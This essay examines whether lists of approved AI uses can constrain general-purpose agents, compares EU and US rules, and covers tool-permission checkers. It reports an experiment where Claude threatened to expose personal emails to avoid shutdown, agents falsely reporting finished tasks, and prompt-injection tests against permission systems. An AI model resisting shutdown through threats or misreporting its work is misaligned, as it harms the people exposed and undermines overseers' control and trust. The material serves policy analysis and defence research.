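# Can lists of approved uses constrain general-purpose AI agents?

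## What approved-use lists are and why general-purpose agents strain them

An approved-use list is a list of purposes for artificial intelligence that determines whether a system may be used, whether the people who build or run it have extra duties, or whether it must be reported. A company may let its staff use a chatbot only to draft letters. The European Union attaches strict requirements to AI that screens job applicants. Most US federal agencies publish a yearly record of what they use AI for. The name fits loosely, since only the company in these examples has approved anything, but all three lists govern a system by its described purpose.

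Approved-use lists suit software with one job. An assessment of a program that sorts parcels covers nearly everything the program will ever do. A general-purpose agent is an AI system that can pursue many kinds of goals over several steps by calling tools such as email, files, a browser or code. An assessment of one purpose covers only a small part of what it can do. An agent that has been summarising reports can draft a contract or check a year of expenses as soon as a user types a different instruction, without anyone installing new software.

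### Use cases and how people write them down

The entries on these lists are use cases. A use case is a described purpose and setting in which people use an AI system, such as summarising help-desk tickets in an IT department. Federal agencies must report their AI by use case, so the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for them, has to define the term. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as "the specific scenario in which AI is designed, developed, procured, or used" to advance an agency's work. Each scenario is a separate use case, so one chatbot licence can be used for dozens of them.

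Entries vary widely in how specifically they describe a use. OMB names twenty common uses that agencies may report in bulk, ranging from unlocking a phone by facial recognition to generating code. The phone-unlocking entry describes fairly completely what the software does, but the code-generation entry doesn't specify whether the code tidies a spreadsheet or calculates somebody's pension.

How precise an entry is depends partly on its drafting. *Scope Creep & Deployment Beyond Intended Use*, a practitioner's guide to risk controls, rejects "for customer service" as an entry because no auditor could check a system against it. The guide prefers wording that limits the system to product enquiries from existing customers on one web chat channel and rules out financial advice, contract variations and complaint handling. A good entry on this model also records which data the system may process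 and what people may do with its output. The last item is easy to leave out, and the example at the end of this section depends on it.

European law has a concept similar to the use case, called the intended purpose. This is the use that a provider (the company that develops a system or puts it on the market) intends for it, including the context and conditions of use. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the evidence for this purpose comes from the provider's instructions, marketing, statements and technical documents. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work, does not write those documents, and anyone can read them before the system has done anything.

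### Three kinds of list

What separates one list from another is the fate of a use that nobody put on it.

An allowlist forbids any use that isn't on it. If a bank's allowlist for its AI assistant contains only translation and meeting notes, the assistant may not draft a loan decision, even if that would be sensible. Anyone who wants a new use must get it added to the list first.

A trigger list attaches extra duties to the uses it names and leaves other uses free of them. The best-known example is the EU AI Act's *Annex III*. It covers eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and migration, and a system intended for one of the uses it describes generally counts as high-risk and must meet strict requirements. Annex III does not approve the uses it lists, though people sometimes read it as a catalogue of what Europe permits. Three of its eight areas cover uses only "in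 so far as their use is permitted" under other law, so a company can find its product there and still have no right to sell it. The Commission similarly warns in its draft guidelines that a use is not lawful just because it appears among the worked examples. The duties for Annex III uses do not apply until 2 December 2027, because an amendment to the Act delayed them.

A use missing from an inventory is a gap in the record, and the remedy is to report the use. US federal agencies, apart from the Defense Department and the intelligence community, must inventory their AI use cases at least once a year and publish a version. OMB tells agencies to include a use if they are unsure about it. The inventory also covers uses still under development and those dropped since the previous year.

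The federal inventory records AI use cases but does not authorise them. Permission comes from other procedures, some set up and others left in place by the OMB memorandum that governs federal AI, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum keeps the acceptance of risk for a use case separate from the older process by which agencies authorise information systems. The inventory form has a field for whether a use case has such an authorisation, but a use case without one would still belong in the inventory.

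Real schemes combine different kinds of list. Vought's memorandum requires the inventory and also contains a trigger list of fifteen categories of purpose that agencies must presume to be high-impact. A use is high-impact when the AI's output serves as a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights, safety or access to things like housing and employment. Agencies must test such uses, assess their effects and monitor them, or stop. Vought says the fifteen categories are not exhaustive and tells agencies to go by the definition, so these duties can apply to a federal use that isn't on the list. The American trigger list is therefore more open than Annex III, where a use outside the described categories stays outside until the Commission amends them.

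### How an agent works

Hannah Moran of the AI company Anthropic defines agents as "models using tools in a loop" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model is a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. A tool is an operation that other software can carry out, such as searching a database or sending an email.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the loop through which a model uses tools. An application sends the model a request together with descriptions of the available tools. The model outputs a structured message that names a tool and supplies the details, such as a ticket search with a date range. Ordinary software runs the search and sends the result back as text. The model then outputs either another tool request or a final answer, which ends the loop. The model never runs anything itself. Because every action passes through ordinary software, that software can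 block some of them. A tool permission is a technical rule that determines which tools, data and actions an agent can reach.

Once a model has the text, it needs no tools for work that consists only of reading and writing text. Anthropic gives summarisation and translation as examples. An agent doing such work can therefore switch from one purpose to another without changing the tools it calls.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes agents in which a language model determines the actions, their order and their number during the work. In older programs, a developer fixed the sequence of steps in advance. An agent handling a customer complaint might open the ticket, find the customer's account, write an answer, check it against company policy and send it, but the next ticket might require different steps. An official who approves "answering customer tickets" therefore approves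 a description of a goal before the steps to reach it have been determined.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat generality as a matter of degree, from agents built for a single task to agents that shift between domains. An organisation can narrow an agent with instructions and tool permissions, but the underlying model is usually broad. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, observe that the vast majority of agents share the same basic design, a language model that calls tools. Their legal position depends instead on the domain, the kind of external action they take and whose rights are at stake. An agent that answers customers and one that ranks job applicants may be nearly identical inside, but the AI Act mostly imposes transparency duties for the first and classifies the second as high-risk.

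An agent's purpose is hard to infer from the outside, even for the company that supplies the model. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on nearly a million tool calls that customers' agents made through its public interface. The company could classify single actions but could not reliably link separate requests into one session. A database query looks much the same whether the agent is summarizing a record or investigating the person who wrote it.

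*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the AI Act rests on three assumptions: people can draw a boundary around a system when they deploy it, its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and each party's role is clear. The paper accepts that these assumptions may be workable for many conventional systems but calls them brittle for agents. It criticises one law, but any list of approved uses written before the work begins also depends on the assumption about boundaries.

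### Three sources of scope creep

Scope creep is the use or behaviour of an AI system beyond the purpose for which someone assessed and approved it. The word "creep" suggests a slow drift, which describes only some cases. It helps to ask who or what caused the system to go beyond its approved purpose.

Sometimes the organisation gives the system a new purpose. The practitioner's guide gives the example of a company that sets up a chatbot to answer frequently asked questions and then, step by step, configures it to handle complaints and decide refunds. Each step looks reasonable, and nobody repeats the risk assessment. Rule-makers have anticipated such changes. Vought counts a significant change of intended purpose as a "significant modification", which can make earlier evaluations misleading. In Europe, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take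 on the provider's obligations. Such a change also tends to leave traces, because somebody has to alter settings, write new instructions or buy something.

A user can also ask a general-purpose agent for something new without changing any settings, and the agent will often do it. The people who keep the list may never find out. The same request would fail with single-purpose software such as the parcel sorter, which has nowhere to type it.

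An agent can also go beyond its task. In 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine, with instructions to stock it, set prices and make a profit. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that Claude once proposed to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and red tie. When people told it that it was a computer program, it tried to contact the company's security team. Nobody had asked for that, and it is hard to imagine an entry for "running a vending machine" that would have ruled it out in advance.

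These sources can combine. In a later version of the experiment, at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, the agent lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Gardhouse and colleagues stress how easily users could manipulate the system's decisions, so it seems wrong to blame the agent alone. The distinction between sources still matters for lists, because lists are written for people. A manager who reconfigures a chatbot can read the list, and so can a user in a hurry, though the user might not. The list affects an agent only if somebody has turned the entry into instructions or restrictions that apply while the agent runs.

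### The help-desk example

Suppose an IT department approves an agent to summarise help-desk tickets. The agent's only tool lets it read the ticket database. Every Monday it writes a page on what broke, how often, and how long repairs took. Each ticket records the name of the technician who handled it, when it was opened and closed, and the messages exchanged.

A manager asks the agent to rank the support staff from best to worst, using last quarter's tickets. The agent reads the same tickets through the same tool and writes another page of text, but it is now evaluating workers, and nobody assessed it for that purpose. It may well rank the technician who takes the hardest faults last, because hard faults take longest to close. The stakes are different too. *Recital 57* of the EU AI Act justifies listing worker evaluation as high-risk by its possible effect on careers, livelihoods and workers'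 rights.

An allowlist whose only entry is "summarising help-desk tickets" forbids the ranking. If the entry were "analysing help-desk tickets", the manager would have a decent argument that the ranking was allowed.

Under a trigger list, the ranking may go ahead, but with duties attached. Annex III does not mention summarising tickets, but its point 4(b) covers systems intended to monitor and evaluate the performance of people at work. Examples in the European Commission's *Employment* guidance show that two systems using routine workplace records can be classified differently. A system that gathers monthly attendance records into reports for managers falls under an exception for preparatory tasks because it doesn't score anyone. A law firm's system that turns billing hours and responsiveness to email into a score for sharing out work is high-risk. The help-desk case is more complicated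 because classification under the AI Act depends on the provider's intended purpose, and the manager is not the provider.

A federal agency would be subject to the yearly inventory. Managing and prioritising help-desk tickets is one of OMB's twenty common uses, so the agency might cover the original agent with a bulk certification. Performance management of federal staff is among Vought's presumed high-impact categories, and a high-impact use needs an individual entry as well as the safeguards. Whether the ranking is high-impact depends on what the manager does with it. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Scott Kupor (2026), director of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, applies the "principal basis" test to hiring. In Kupor's view, an AI output is generally not the principal basis for a decision if an official independently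 reviews the underlying record and decides on that, but this exception does not cover an official who merely ratifies the output. By analogy, a manager who hands out bonuses straight from the ranking has created a high-impact use. The agency might record it in the inventory months later, if somebody recognised that a single typed request was a use case.

Meanwhile, the manager has the ranking. It would have appeared just as quickly under any of the three lists, unless a person or software had acted on the list beforehand. So we need evidence on whether a list changes what agents do or only what people write about them.

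## The case for governing by listed uses and the case against it

The help-desk agent reads the same tickets whether it is summarising faults or ranking technicians. Critics of use lists conclude that approving the summaries settles very little. Defenders conclude that rules should apply to uses, because the software is the same in both cases and a rule about the software could not separate summarising faults from ranking technicians, which can threaten someone's career.

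### The argument from context

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) makes the defenders' case most fully. It starts with task-specific systems, which developers train to predict one thing. Systems that screen tenants, score borrowers or sort job applicants all help someone make a decision about a person, and they raise the same worries about fairness and accountability, so one set of rules can cover many uses. A general-purpose model can do this screening too, but people also use it to write children's stories, which may contain unsuitable content; to draft legal documents, where it may invent things or expose a client's secrets; and to write code, which may have security holes.

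A legislator who wants one rule for the model has to leave out whatever is particular to each of these uses. That leaves mostly technical criteria, such as the model's size or the computing used to train it. Regulators like these criteria because they can measure them, but they are poor indicators of harm. A threshold on computing power can miss a misinformation bot that took little computing to train and cover a climate model that took a lot. Wang and colleagues conclude that rules aimed at general-purpose systems tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance", and they want regulators to target use cases and consequences instead.

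Rules about a technology also give people a reason to switch to another one. The paper's example is EU law on genetically modified crops, which targets plants altered with recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to mutagenesis, which uses chemicals or radiation to cause random mutations. This produced crops with the traits they wanted that fell outside the rule, but possibly with greater risks to food safety and the environment.

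Wang and colleagues make an exception for rules about the technology itself when regulating uses is impractical, the harm is severe and plausibly due to the technology, and the rule's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. A rule against helping with biological weapons could qualify, because regulators would not want to wait for that use to occur before classifying it. A required filter that stops image generators from making intimate images of real people without their consent could also qualify.

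Nannini and colleagues reach a similar view by examining which EU laws apply to nine common kinds of agent. An agent that processes invoices mainly raises data-protection duties, but it becomes high-risk if it assesses people's creditworthiness. An agent that monitors servers becomes high-risk if it manages critical infrastructure. A single rule for all agents would be too strict for one that summarises meeting notes or too lax for one that decides who gets a loan, which is why defenders say that duties should be proportionate to risk.

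### What a list adds

The argument so far supports regulating uses, which a law can do without listing them. A general ban on discrimination in hiring applies to any hiring software, whether or not anyone has listed it. Defenders of lists need a further reason, and they usually cite legal certainty and a clear owner for each use.

Listing uses does give companies more certainty. A company that sells an agent for screening CVs can look up point 4(a) of Annex III and see that it covers its product. Nannini and colleagues read the Act to mean that it makes no difference what the company calls its technology. They say EU legislators deliberately left the word "agent" out of the Act so that they would not have to rewrite its definitions with every new design.

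A closed list of uses gives certainty, but because it is a fixed rule, it can cover both too much and too little. Wang and colleagues make this complaint about thresholds on computing power, but they concede in a footnote that the fault lies with fixed rules as opposed to open standards. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of the AI Act in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a paper with funding from Microsoft. They argue that a requirement that suits credit scoring in a bank may be wrong for content moderation on a platform, and that deepfakes do not fit neatly into the high-risk categories. They add that detailed process rules turn compliance into box-ticking. A regulator can check that a company ran a test without judging whether the test made anything safer.

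A use list may be easier to evade than a technical threshold. The seed producers had to change how they bred plants to avoid a threshold, but a software company might avoid a listed use just by changing how it describes its product, unless the law lets authorities look past that description.

*Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026) raises a different objection, that sorting systems by intended use groups very different ones together. On its reading of the AI Act, a robot that comforts a grieving child and an algorithm that suggests videos both count as "limited risk". Legislators could partly fix such coarse tiers by adding more entries, but this would not help much with an agent that moves from one listed use to another within a few hours.

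On ownership, defenders of listed uses are right that the developer of a general-purpose model can't know most of what its customers will do with it. Wang and colleagues compare the developer to a telephone maker, whom courts do not hold liable for crimes that people organise over the phone. They would still hold developers partly responsible, because a handful of companies control the models everyone else depends on. But an organisation that uses a model for hiring knows that it is hiring, and if the list has an entry for that use, a regulator can identify whom to question.

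Organizations do not always make clear who is responsible, even when a rule requires it. Reed and colleagues cite a review by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, of the first risk assessments that online services made under the Online Safety Act. Ofcom found that many of the services had failed to identify clearly who was responsible for the assessment process.

### The argument from generality

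Gardhouse and colleagues make the main case against governing by listed uses. They argue that the AI Act assumes a bounded system with a stable risk profile. The Act classifies a system by its intended use before the system reaches the market, and that classification determines which duties apply. If a company then connects the agent to a payment system, or lets it send email without asking, the agent becomes more dangerous but its intended purpose stays the same. In the paper's words, "heightened risks are not met with heightened regulatory obligations".

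Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. An approval rests on an assessment of a described use.
2. The description does not limit what the agent can do.
3. So the assessment does not cover what the agent may do.

The claim about approvals is broadly right, but it fits some schemes better than others. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose. An assessment of a CV screener should therefore cover more than its one-line entry suggests, such as a manager using it to pick people for redundancy. An inventory, by contrast, may list a use that no one has assessed.

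The description in the register can't itself stop the software from querying a database, but the agent may have other limits. The help-desk agent has one tool, which reads tickets, so it can't email anyone or alter the payroll, whatever its entry says. It can still write any text that the tickets support, including the ranking of technicians. An agent with a browser, a mailbox and the ability to run code can do almost anything its model could do. Critics sometimes write as if this were true of every general-purpose agent, which overstates what an agent with few tools can do.

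Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent with *k* tools that takes *n* steps can follow up to *k*<sup>*n*</sup> different paths. With ten tools, six steps allow up to a million paths and seven allow up to ten million. They conclude that nobody can test an agent's behaviour exhaustively in advance, except in trivial cases.

The arithmetic is a weaker argument than it seems, because ordinary software also has far more possible paths than anyone can test. People approve it anyway because testers can usually count on similar inputs giving similar results. That assumption is less safe for agents. Nannini and colleagues note that the same input may lead an agent to call different tools on different runs, and that an update to the underlying model can change its behaviour again. Wang and colleagues favour regulating by use, but they also supply evidence for the critics. Evaluators of a task-specific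 system know what it is supposed to do, can define its inputs, and can repeat one another's results, while evaluators of a general-purpose model have none of these advantages.

Wang and colleagues conclude that evaluators should assess a model together with its application, because testing the model alone can't reveal much about concrete harms. This is probably the best technical argument for use lists, since each entry describes roughly that combination. The argument works as long as the combination doesn't change. If a user can create a new one by typing a sentence, the evaluation of the old one starts to become outdated as soon as people try new uses.

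### Purposes and means

The assessment therefore does not cover everything the agent might do, but how much this matters depends on the type of list. Under an allowlist, ranking technicians is forbidden because nobody has assessed it, so the gap is not a flaw in the list, though the list still has to be enforced. Under a trigger list, the gap is more serious because a risky new use may not match any entry.

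A harder case is an agent that sticks to its approved purpose but pursues it by means nobody considered. Gardhouse and colleagues recount another experiment, in which Anthropic gave Claude a broad goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness, and access to a simulated company's email. Claude learned from the emails that the company's leaders planned to shut it down, reasoned that it could not pursue the goal offline, and threatened to reveal personal information from the emails unless the company cancelled the shutdown.

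This simulation can't measure how often agents in ordinary offices do such things, but it does show why a list of purposes is the wrong tool for preventing some failures. Claude's purpose never changed, so an auditor who compared its goal with an approved entry would have found that they matched exactly.

Reed and colleagues distinguish between "goal autonomy", which people keep by deciding what an agentic system is for, and "solution autonomy", which lets the system work out how to do it. An entry on a use list describes the goal and leaves the method open.

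One might answer that companies hire accountants even though a job description does not list everything an accountant might do. Reed and colleagues use a similar comparison. As an interim standard, they suggest that an AI system should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation, and that organisations should accept the risk of a rogue agent much as they accept the risk of a rogue employee. But they think agents are less predictable than staff. An agent may mistake a correlation for a cause, and its tolerance for risk may differ from its user's in ways the user can't easily see or correct. A manager can usually guess what an accountant would refuse to do, but this is much harder with an agent that was deployed last month and behaves differently after an update.

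### The reply that lists bind people

Defenders answer that a list is meant to set out what people and organisations may do and what they must answer for, not to control a model. On this view, critics have shown only that a register entry can't restrain software, and nobody had claimed that it could.

European data-protection law gives the reply some support. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the organisation in charge of personal data is responsible for the purposes and means of processing it. Reed and colleagues argue that choosing an agent which picks its own means is itself a decision about means, so the organisation is still responsible for what the agent does. They point to the Dutch tax authority, whose automated scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had personally decided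 to discriminate, but the Dutch data-protection regulator rejected this and held that an organisation is responsible for such a system when it deploys it and uses its output.

The scoring system was not an agent, but the same reasoning applies fairly easily to agents. If the help-desk manager uses the ranking to award bonuses, the IT department can't reply that it approved only summaries. The manager chose a new use and could have read the list. In cases like this, the defenders seem to be right, and the agent's generality mostly doesn't matter.

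The reply is weaker when nobody chose the harmful action. If the blackmail in Anthropic's experiment happened in a real company, somebody might well have to answer for it. But no one there would have broken the use list, and following it more carefully would not have helped. Holding someone responsible afterwards can compensate a victim and may make other companies more careful, but it doesn't help them work out which entry to write.

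Even the legal responsibility is more limited than it looks. Reed and colleagues observe that people's responsibility for the failures of an agent or a machine generally depends on what they could foresee and what precautions they took. Regulators also tend to be more lenient with organisations that followed official guidance. In practice, according to the paper, duties that sound strict amount to something like due diligence, and an organisation can be diligent and still not foresee what its agent will do.

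An organisation that monitors its agents closely also collects evidence against itself, which gives it a reason to monitor them lightly and plead ignorance. Reed and colleagues expect organisations to prefer ignorance when the knowledge would come too late to prevent harm but early enough to establish blame. If that is right, a list that binds people could make them less eager to find out whether they are breaking it.

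Reed and colleagues think that the basic tools of regulation, including required outcomes, guidance and internal governance, still suit agents, but that compliance by checklist will not work. They also say that an organisation can't rely on a policy of reviewing an agent's decisions and has to restrict the agent's scope by technical means. A defender of lists can accept this by treating the list as a statement of what the technical limits should achieve, but this concedes that the list alone is not enough.

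### Whether existing law already reaches agents

The critics and defenders sound furthest apart on current law. Nannini and colleagues are confident that the AI Act applies, arguing that any language model with tools meets every element of its definition of an AI system. They criticise earlier scholars for pointing out strains in the Act without engaging with the technical standards that put its requirements into practice.

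Nannini and colleagues argue that if a provider has documented and tested the way an agent chooses among a fixed set of tools, that behaviour is part of the approved system and needs no new assessment. An agent that retrains itself on data from its work may need one. The hardest case is an agent that gradually extends its own scope, for example by combining its tools in ways the provider never documented. If the agent is high-risk and the provider can't trace such drift, they hold that it can't lawfully go on the European market. They wrote in April 2026, before the amendment that postponed the high-risk requirements, so for Annex III uses this ban would now take effect in December 2027.

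Gardhouse and colleagues agree that most agents are AI systems under the Act, and they describe the problem as one of "regulatory fit" rather than scope. They worry that many agents never count as high-risk, so most of the Act's duties never apply to them.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to once the categories are taken into account. Nannini and colleagues' ban on untraceable drift protects people only from agents that are already high-risk. For other agents, they find that EU cybersecurity law can require secure software, but that no law requires in advance that a stand-alone agent avoid harming people in normal use. They call this "a gap that no ex-ante regime currently fills". An agent approved for summarising tickets falls into that gap until somebody classifies the ranking as a new use. Protection in both papers therefore depends heavily on the list, and the main disagreement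 is over how far to trust it.

Reed and colleagues look beyond the AI Act and find that laws differ in how well they cover agents. Data-protection law covers them quite well, for the reasons the Dutch case illustrates. Platform law covers them less well because its drafters assumed users would supply the content. When Ofcom investigated the social network X over illegal AI-generated images, it could examine how X handled the risk that users would encounter them, but it had no power to investigate Grok's creation of such images when people used the AI service separately from X.

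Critics of listed uses still need to explain what should replace them. Gardhouse and colleagues mention laws in California and New York that impose duties on developers based largely on their size. Such laws avoid the need to predict uses, but they miss capable agents from small companies. They also seem open to Wang and colleagues' charge of shallowness, since one can't tell from a developer's revenue whether a customer is ranking employees. Gardhouse and colleagues would rather see regulators look at the tools and permissions that shape what an agent does, though this proposal has its own difficulties.

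### Facts that would move either side

Both sides argue mainly from legal texts and particular cases. Several of their disagreements come down to matters that people could go and check.

One question is whether lists record what people do with AI, since regulating by use is only practical if somebody knows the uses. Nannini and colleagues cite a survey of criminal justice in England and Wales that found 61 AI tools across 45 police forces. About a third of the tools used large language models, mostly for summarising, transcribing and finding information, and the forces had no common system of oversight or transparency. An entry such as "summarising" can also conceal a change of use. The defenders' position will be much stronger if official inventories capture changes like the help-desk ranking, and weaker if they mainly record what an organisation bought.

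The two sides also expect different responses from providers of general-purpose products. According to Nannini and colleagues, a provider that can't predict its customers' uses can either exclude the risky ones by contract and by technical means, or build to the strictest standard that any foreseeable use would require. The defenders' case depends on providers taking one of these options seriously. Critics suspect that many will write a disclaimer and keep selling the same product, which would leave the classification formally accurate but nearly useless.

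Inside companies, employees under an allowlist must also give up something useful, often when nobody is watching and the forbidden request would save them an afternoon. Defenders who claim that lists bind people assume that enough employees know the list and follow it, or that the company has built its limits into the software. Reed and colleagues point out that a customer may also settle on new uses after buying a system, when the supplier can no longer adjust the safeguards.

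Finally, somebody has to notice a breach. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that the AI Act relies largely on reports that companies make before a product reaches the market, which may be accurate at the time but miss what the agent does later. The European Commission's AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, and the experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models wanted 200 people working on the Act. More inspectors would not solve everything, because agents can misreport their own work. Nannini and colleagues cite a study in which agents reported finishing a task when the state of the computer system showed that they hadn't. An organisation that wants to know whether an agent kept to its entry therefore has to check the systems the agent touched, not just read the agent's own account.

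## The case for listing tools and actions instead of purposes

An organisation that checks afterwards which systems an agent accessed could also decide beforehand which ones it may access. Gardhouse and colleagues want regulators to look at tools and permissions, and many security researchers take a similar position. Because software can't recognise a purpose, these researchers list the tools and data an agent may use and the actions it may take.

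Purposes were hard to verify before AI agents existed. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) examined rules that let hospital staff use medical records only for purposes such as treatment. A physician who sends a patient's X-ray to their own private clinic may want a better diagnosis or the fee. The transfer looks the same either way, so an auditor who sees only the physician's actions can never be sure of the purpose. Software that supervises an AI agent has the same problem and less time, because it must decide before the agent acts. But it does have an exact record of the tool the agent is trying to use and the details of the request.

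*Before the Tool Call* (2026) takes the strongest position, calling the gap between what agents can do and what they should do "an authorization problem, not an alignment problem". On this view, if software can block wrong actions, a company doesn't need to wait for models that reliably choose the right ones.

The usual rule for writing such lists is least privilege, which means that a person or program should have only the permissions that the job requires. Computer scientists formalised this rule in the 1970s. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies it to agents and adds that they should be given permissions for the current task rather than permanently.

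### From a proposed call to a decision

A permission system adds a checker to the agent's loop, between the model and the software that runs its tools. A call then goes through these steps:

1. The agent proposes a call, such as "read tickets" with a queue and a range of dates.
2. The checker, which runs outside the model, looks up the rules for that tool.
3. It compares the details of the call with the rules, including the file, account or person that the call would affect.
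4. It lets the call through, refuses it, or holds it until a person decides.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) is a checker of this kind. It applies the rules that forbid a call before those that allow it, and it blocks any call that matches no rule. After blocking a call, it can stop the agent, ask the user, or send the agent an error message with the reason so that the agent can try something else. The decision itself doesn't involve a language model, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same answer.

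The details of a tool call can matter more than the tool's name. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a checker that runs on a different machine from the agent. The checker first tests whether the user's role permits the tool, then whether the file path, web address or recipient is acceptable, and finally whether the agent has used up its quota. An employee's role may permit fetching web pages, but every fetch fails if the list of acceptable addresses is empty.

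*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) divides least privilege into several levels. A developer can limit which tools the agent has, whether it may use a given tool at the current step, and what details it may supply to that tool. The developer can also limit how much data a tool returns to the model, and how much authority the agent may pass to a second agent that does part of the work.

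Developers can add such checks fairly easily to existing software that lets another program block a call before it runs, as a coding toolkit in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) does. Developers often have to add the checks themselves. The agent frameworks that *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited let developers choose an agent's tools but did not authorise each call by default.

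### A policy for the help-desk agent

Suppose the IT department wants the help-desk agent to draft replies as well as summarise tickets, and connects it to the staff directory so that it can find out where people work. A short policy might look like this:

| Tool | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read tickets | IT queue, last seven days | Allow |
| Draft a reply | Ticket is open | Allow |
| Send a reply | Any | Ask a technician |
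| Look up a colleague | Name, office and department only | Allow |
| Change the staff directory | Any | Refuse |
| Any other tool | Any | Refuse |

Suppose someone who has moved offices files a ticket asking the help desk to correct the directory. The agent proposes the change, but the checker finds the rule against it and refuses, giving the reason. The agent can then draft a reply telling the person whom to ask. The checker gives the same answer whether the agent was trying to be helpful, made a mistake, or followed an instruction that an outsider had planted in the ticket (a prompt injection). Most tests of permission systems use prompt injections.

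The policy works only if the other systems enforce its limits. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a user who permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system then issues the agent a credential for sending mail in general, so the mail service would accept a message to Bob even though it checks the credential correctly. Similarly, if the ticket system recognises only a general permission to edit tickets, an agent permitted to draft a reply might also be able to close the ticket.

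Permissions can also add up to more than anyone intended. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that has to buy one item and passes the job to two other agents, each with permission to buy one. Neither exceeds its own limit, but together they can buy two. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) therefore analyses, before deployment, how the permissions of a company's agents may combine, to find set-ups that need approval steps or a redesign.

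### One policy or a new one for each task

A fixed policy suits an agent with two known jobs but is much harder to write for a general-purpose assistant. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, point out that sending money is right when the user has asked the agent to issue a refund, but is theft when the user has asked it to summarize an inbox. A fixed policy has to allow the payment tool in both cases or in neither.

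In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) tested an agent with file and email tools under different policies. Of 20 tasks, the agent completed an average of 14.0 with no policy and 12.2 with a permissive policy that forbade only deletion. It completed none with a restrictive policy that forbade every change, because every task involved writing something. It completed 12.0 when a language model wrote a new policy for each task.

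The per-task policies also stopped an action that the permissive policy allowed. Tsai and Bagdasarian planted an email that told the agent to forward messages about urgent security problems. The per-task policies blocked forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. This was a small trial with invented tasks, but it illustrates the difficulty of relying on a single fixed policy.

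Tiffany and colleagues defend letting one language model write the rules for another, which may seem circular. They argue that the model writing the policy normally reads only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and finishes before the agent opens any email or web page, so an outsider has no opportunity to plant an instruction. Ordinary software then enforces the policy.

Some tasks can't be specified that early, such as "do what Alice asks in her email". Progent lets a language model propose changes to the policy as the agent learns more, but accepts a change automatically only if the new policy allows no call that the old one didn't. Any other change needs approval from a person or from a rule that the user set earlier. In one set of tests, only 6% of changes needed this approval. A low rate matters because, as Tsai and Bagdasarian note, people who have to confirm too much get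 tired and grant too much.

### How well permission systems do in tests

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks with planted instructions. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% of the time with Progent. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, Progent reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. In these tests, Progent automatically approved every request for wider permissions, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded.

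Some attacks may have failed because the model ignored the planted instruction. Tiffany and colleagues removed this factor by assuming that an attacker controls the agent completely. They then asked whether the policy would still allow any series of calls that achieved the attacker's goal.

They compared two types of per-task policy, a plain allowlist of tool names and Sapien, which also controls the order of calls and checks their details against what the agent has already read. Under Sapien, for example, a refund can go only to someone in the transaction history. The ranges below cover four language models.

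| Measure | Allowlist of tools | Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks blocked, short tasks (AgentDojo) | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| Attacks blocked, 20 long tasks (Toolathlon) | 22.5–35% | 62.5–85% |
| Fewer short tasks completed than with no policy, out of 97 | 0–2 | 1–5 |

On the long tasks, Sapien's agents completed 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 with no policy. The plain allowlist generally did worse than either. A language model wrote the allowlist and had to permit or withhold each sensitive tool for the whole task, so it often withheld one that the agent turned out to need. Sapien's stricter checks increased the average time per task from 548 to 679 seconds across the full set of 108 long tasks.

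The allowlist did poorly on long tasks partly because of how the experiment was designed. Toolathlon contains no attacks, so Tiffany and colleagues wrote their own and aimed them at tools that the task itself required. In one task the agent had to compile interview feedback, and the attacker wanted it to change a candidate's rejection to a "strong hire". An agent that is allowed to write the feedback file can do that without using a forbidden tool. We therefore can't infer from these percentages how often agents in offices go wrong, but they show that a list of tool names does little to separate legitimate uses of a tool from malicious ones.

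In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) reports more disruption to legitimate work. The study used 600 invented office tasks and 15 permissions, weighted by risk. Limiting each department to its usual permissions removed 27.9% of the exposure that an agent with all 15 would have. Adding a classifier that predicted the permissions for each task raised this to 84.4%, but 23% of the test tasks then lacked at least one permission they needed. For real deployment, Noyan had set a 10% limit on such tasks and a standard for precision, but no version of the classifier met both.

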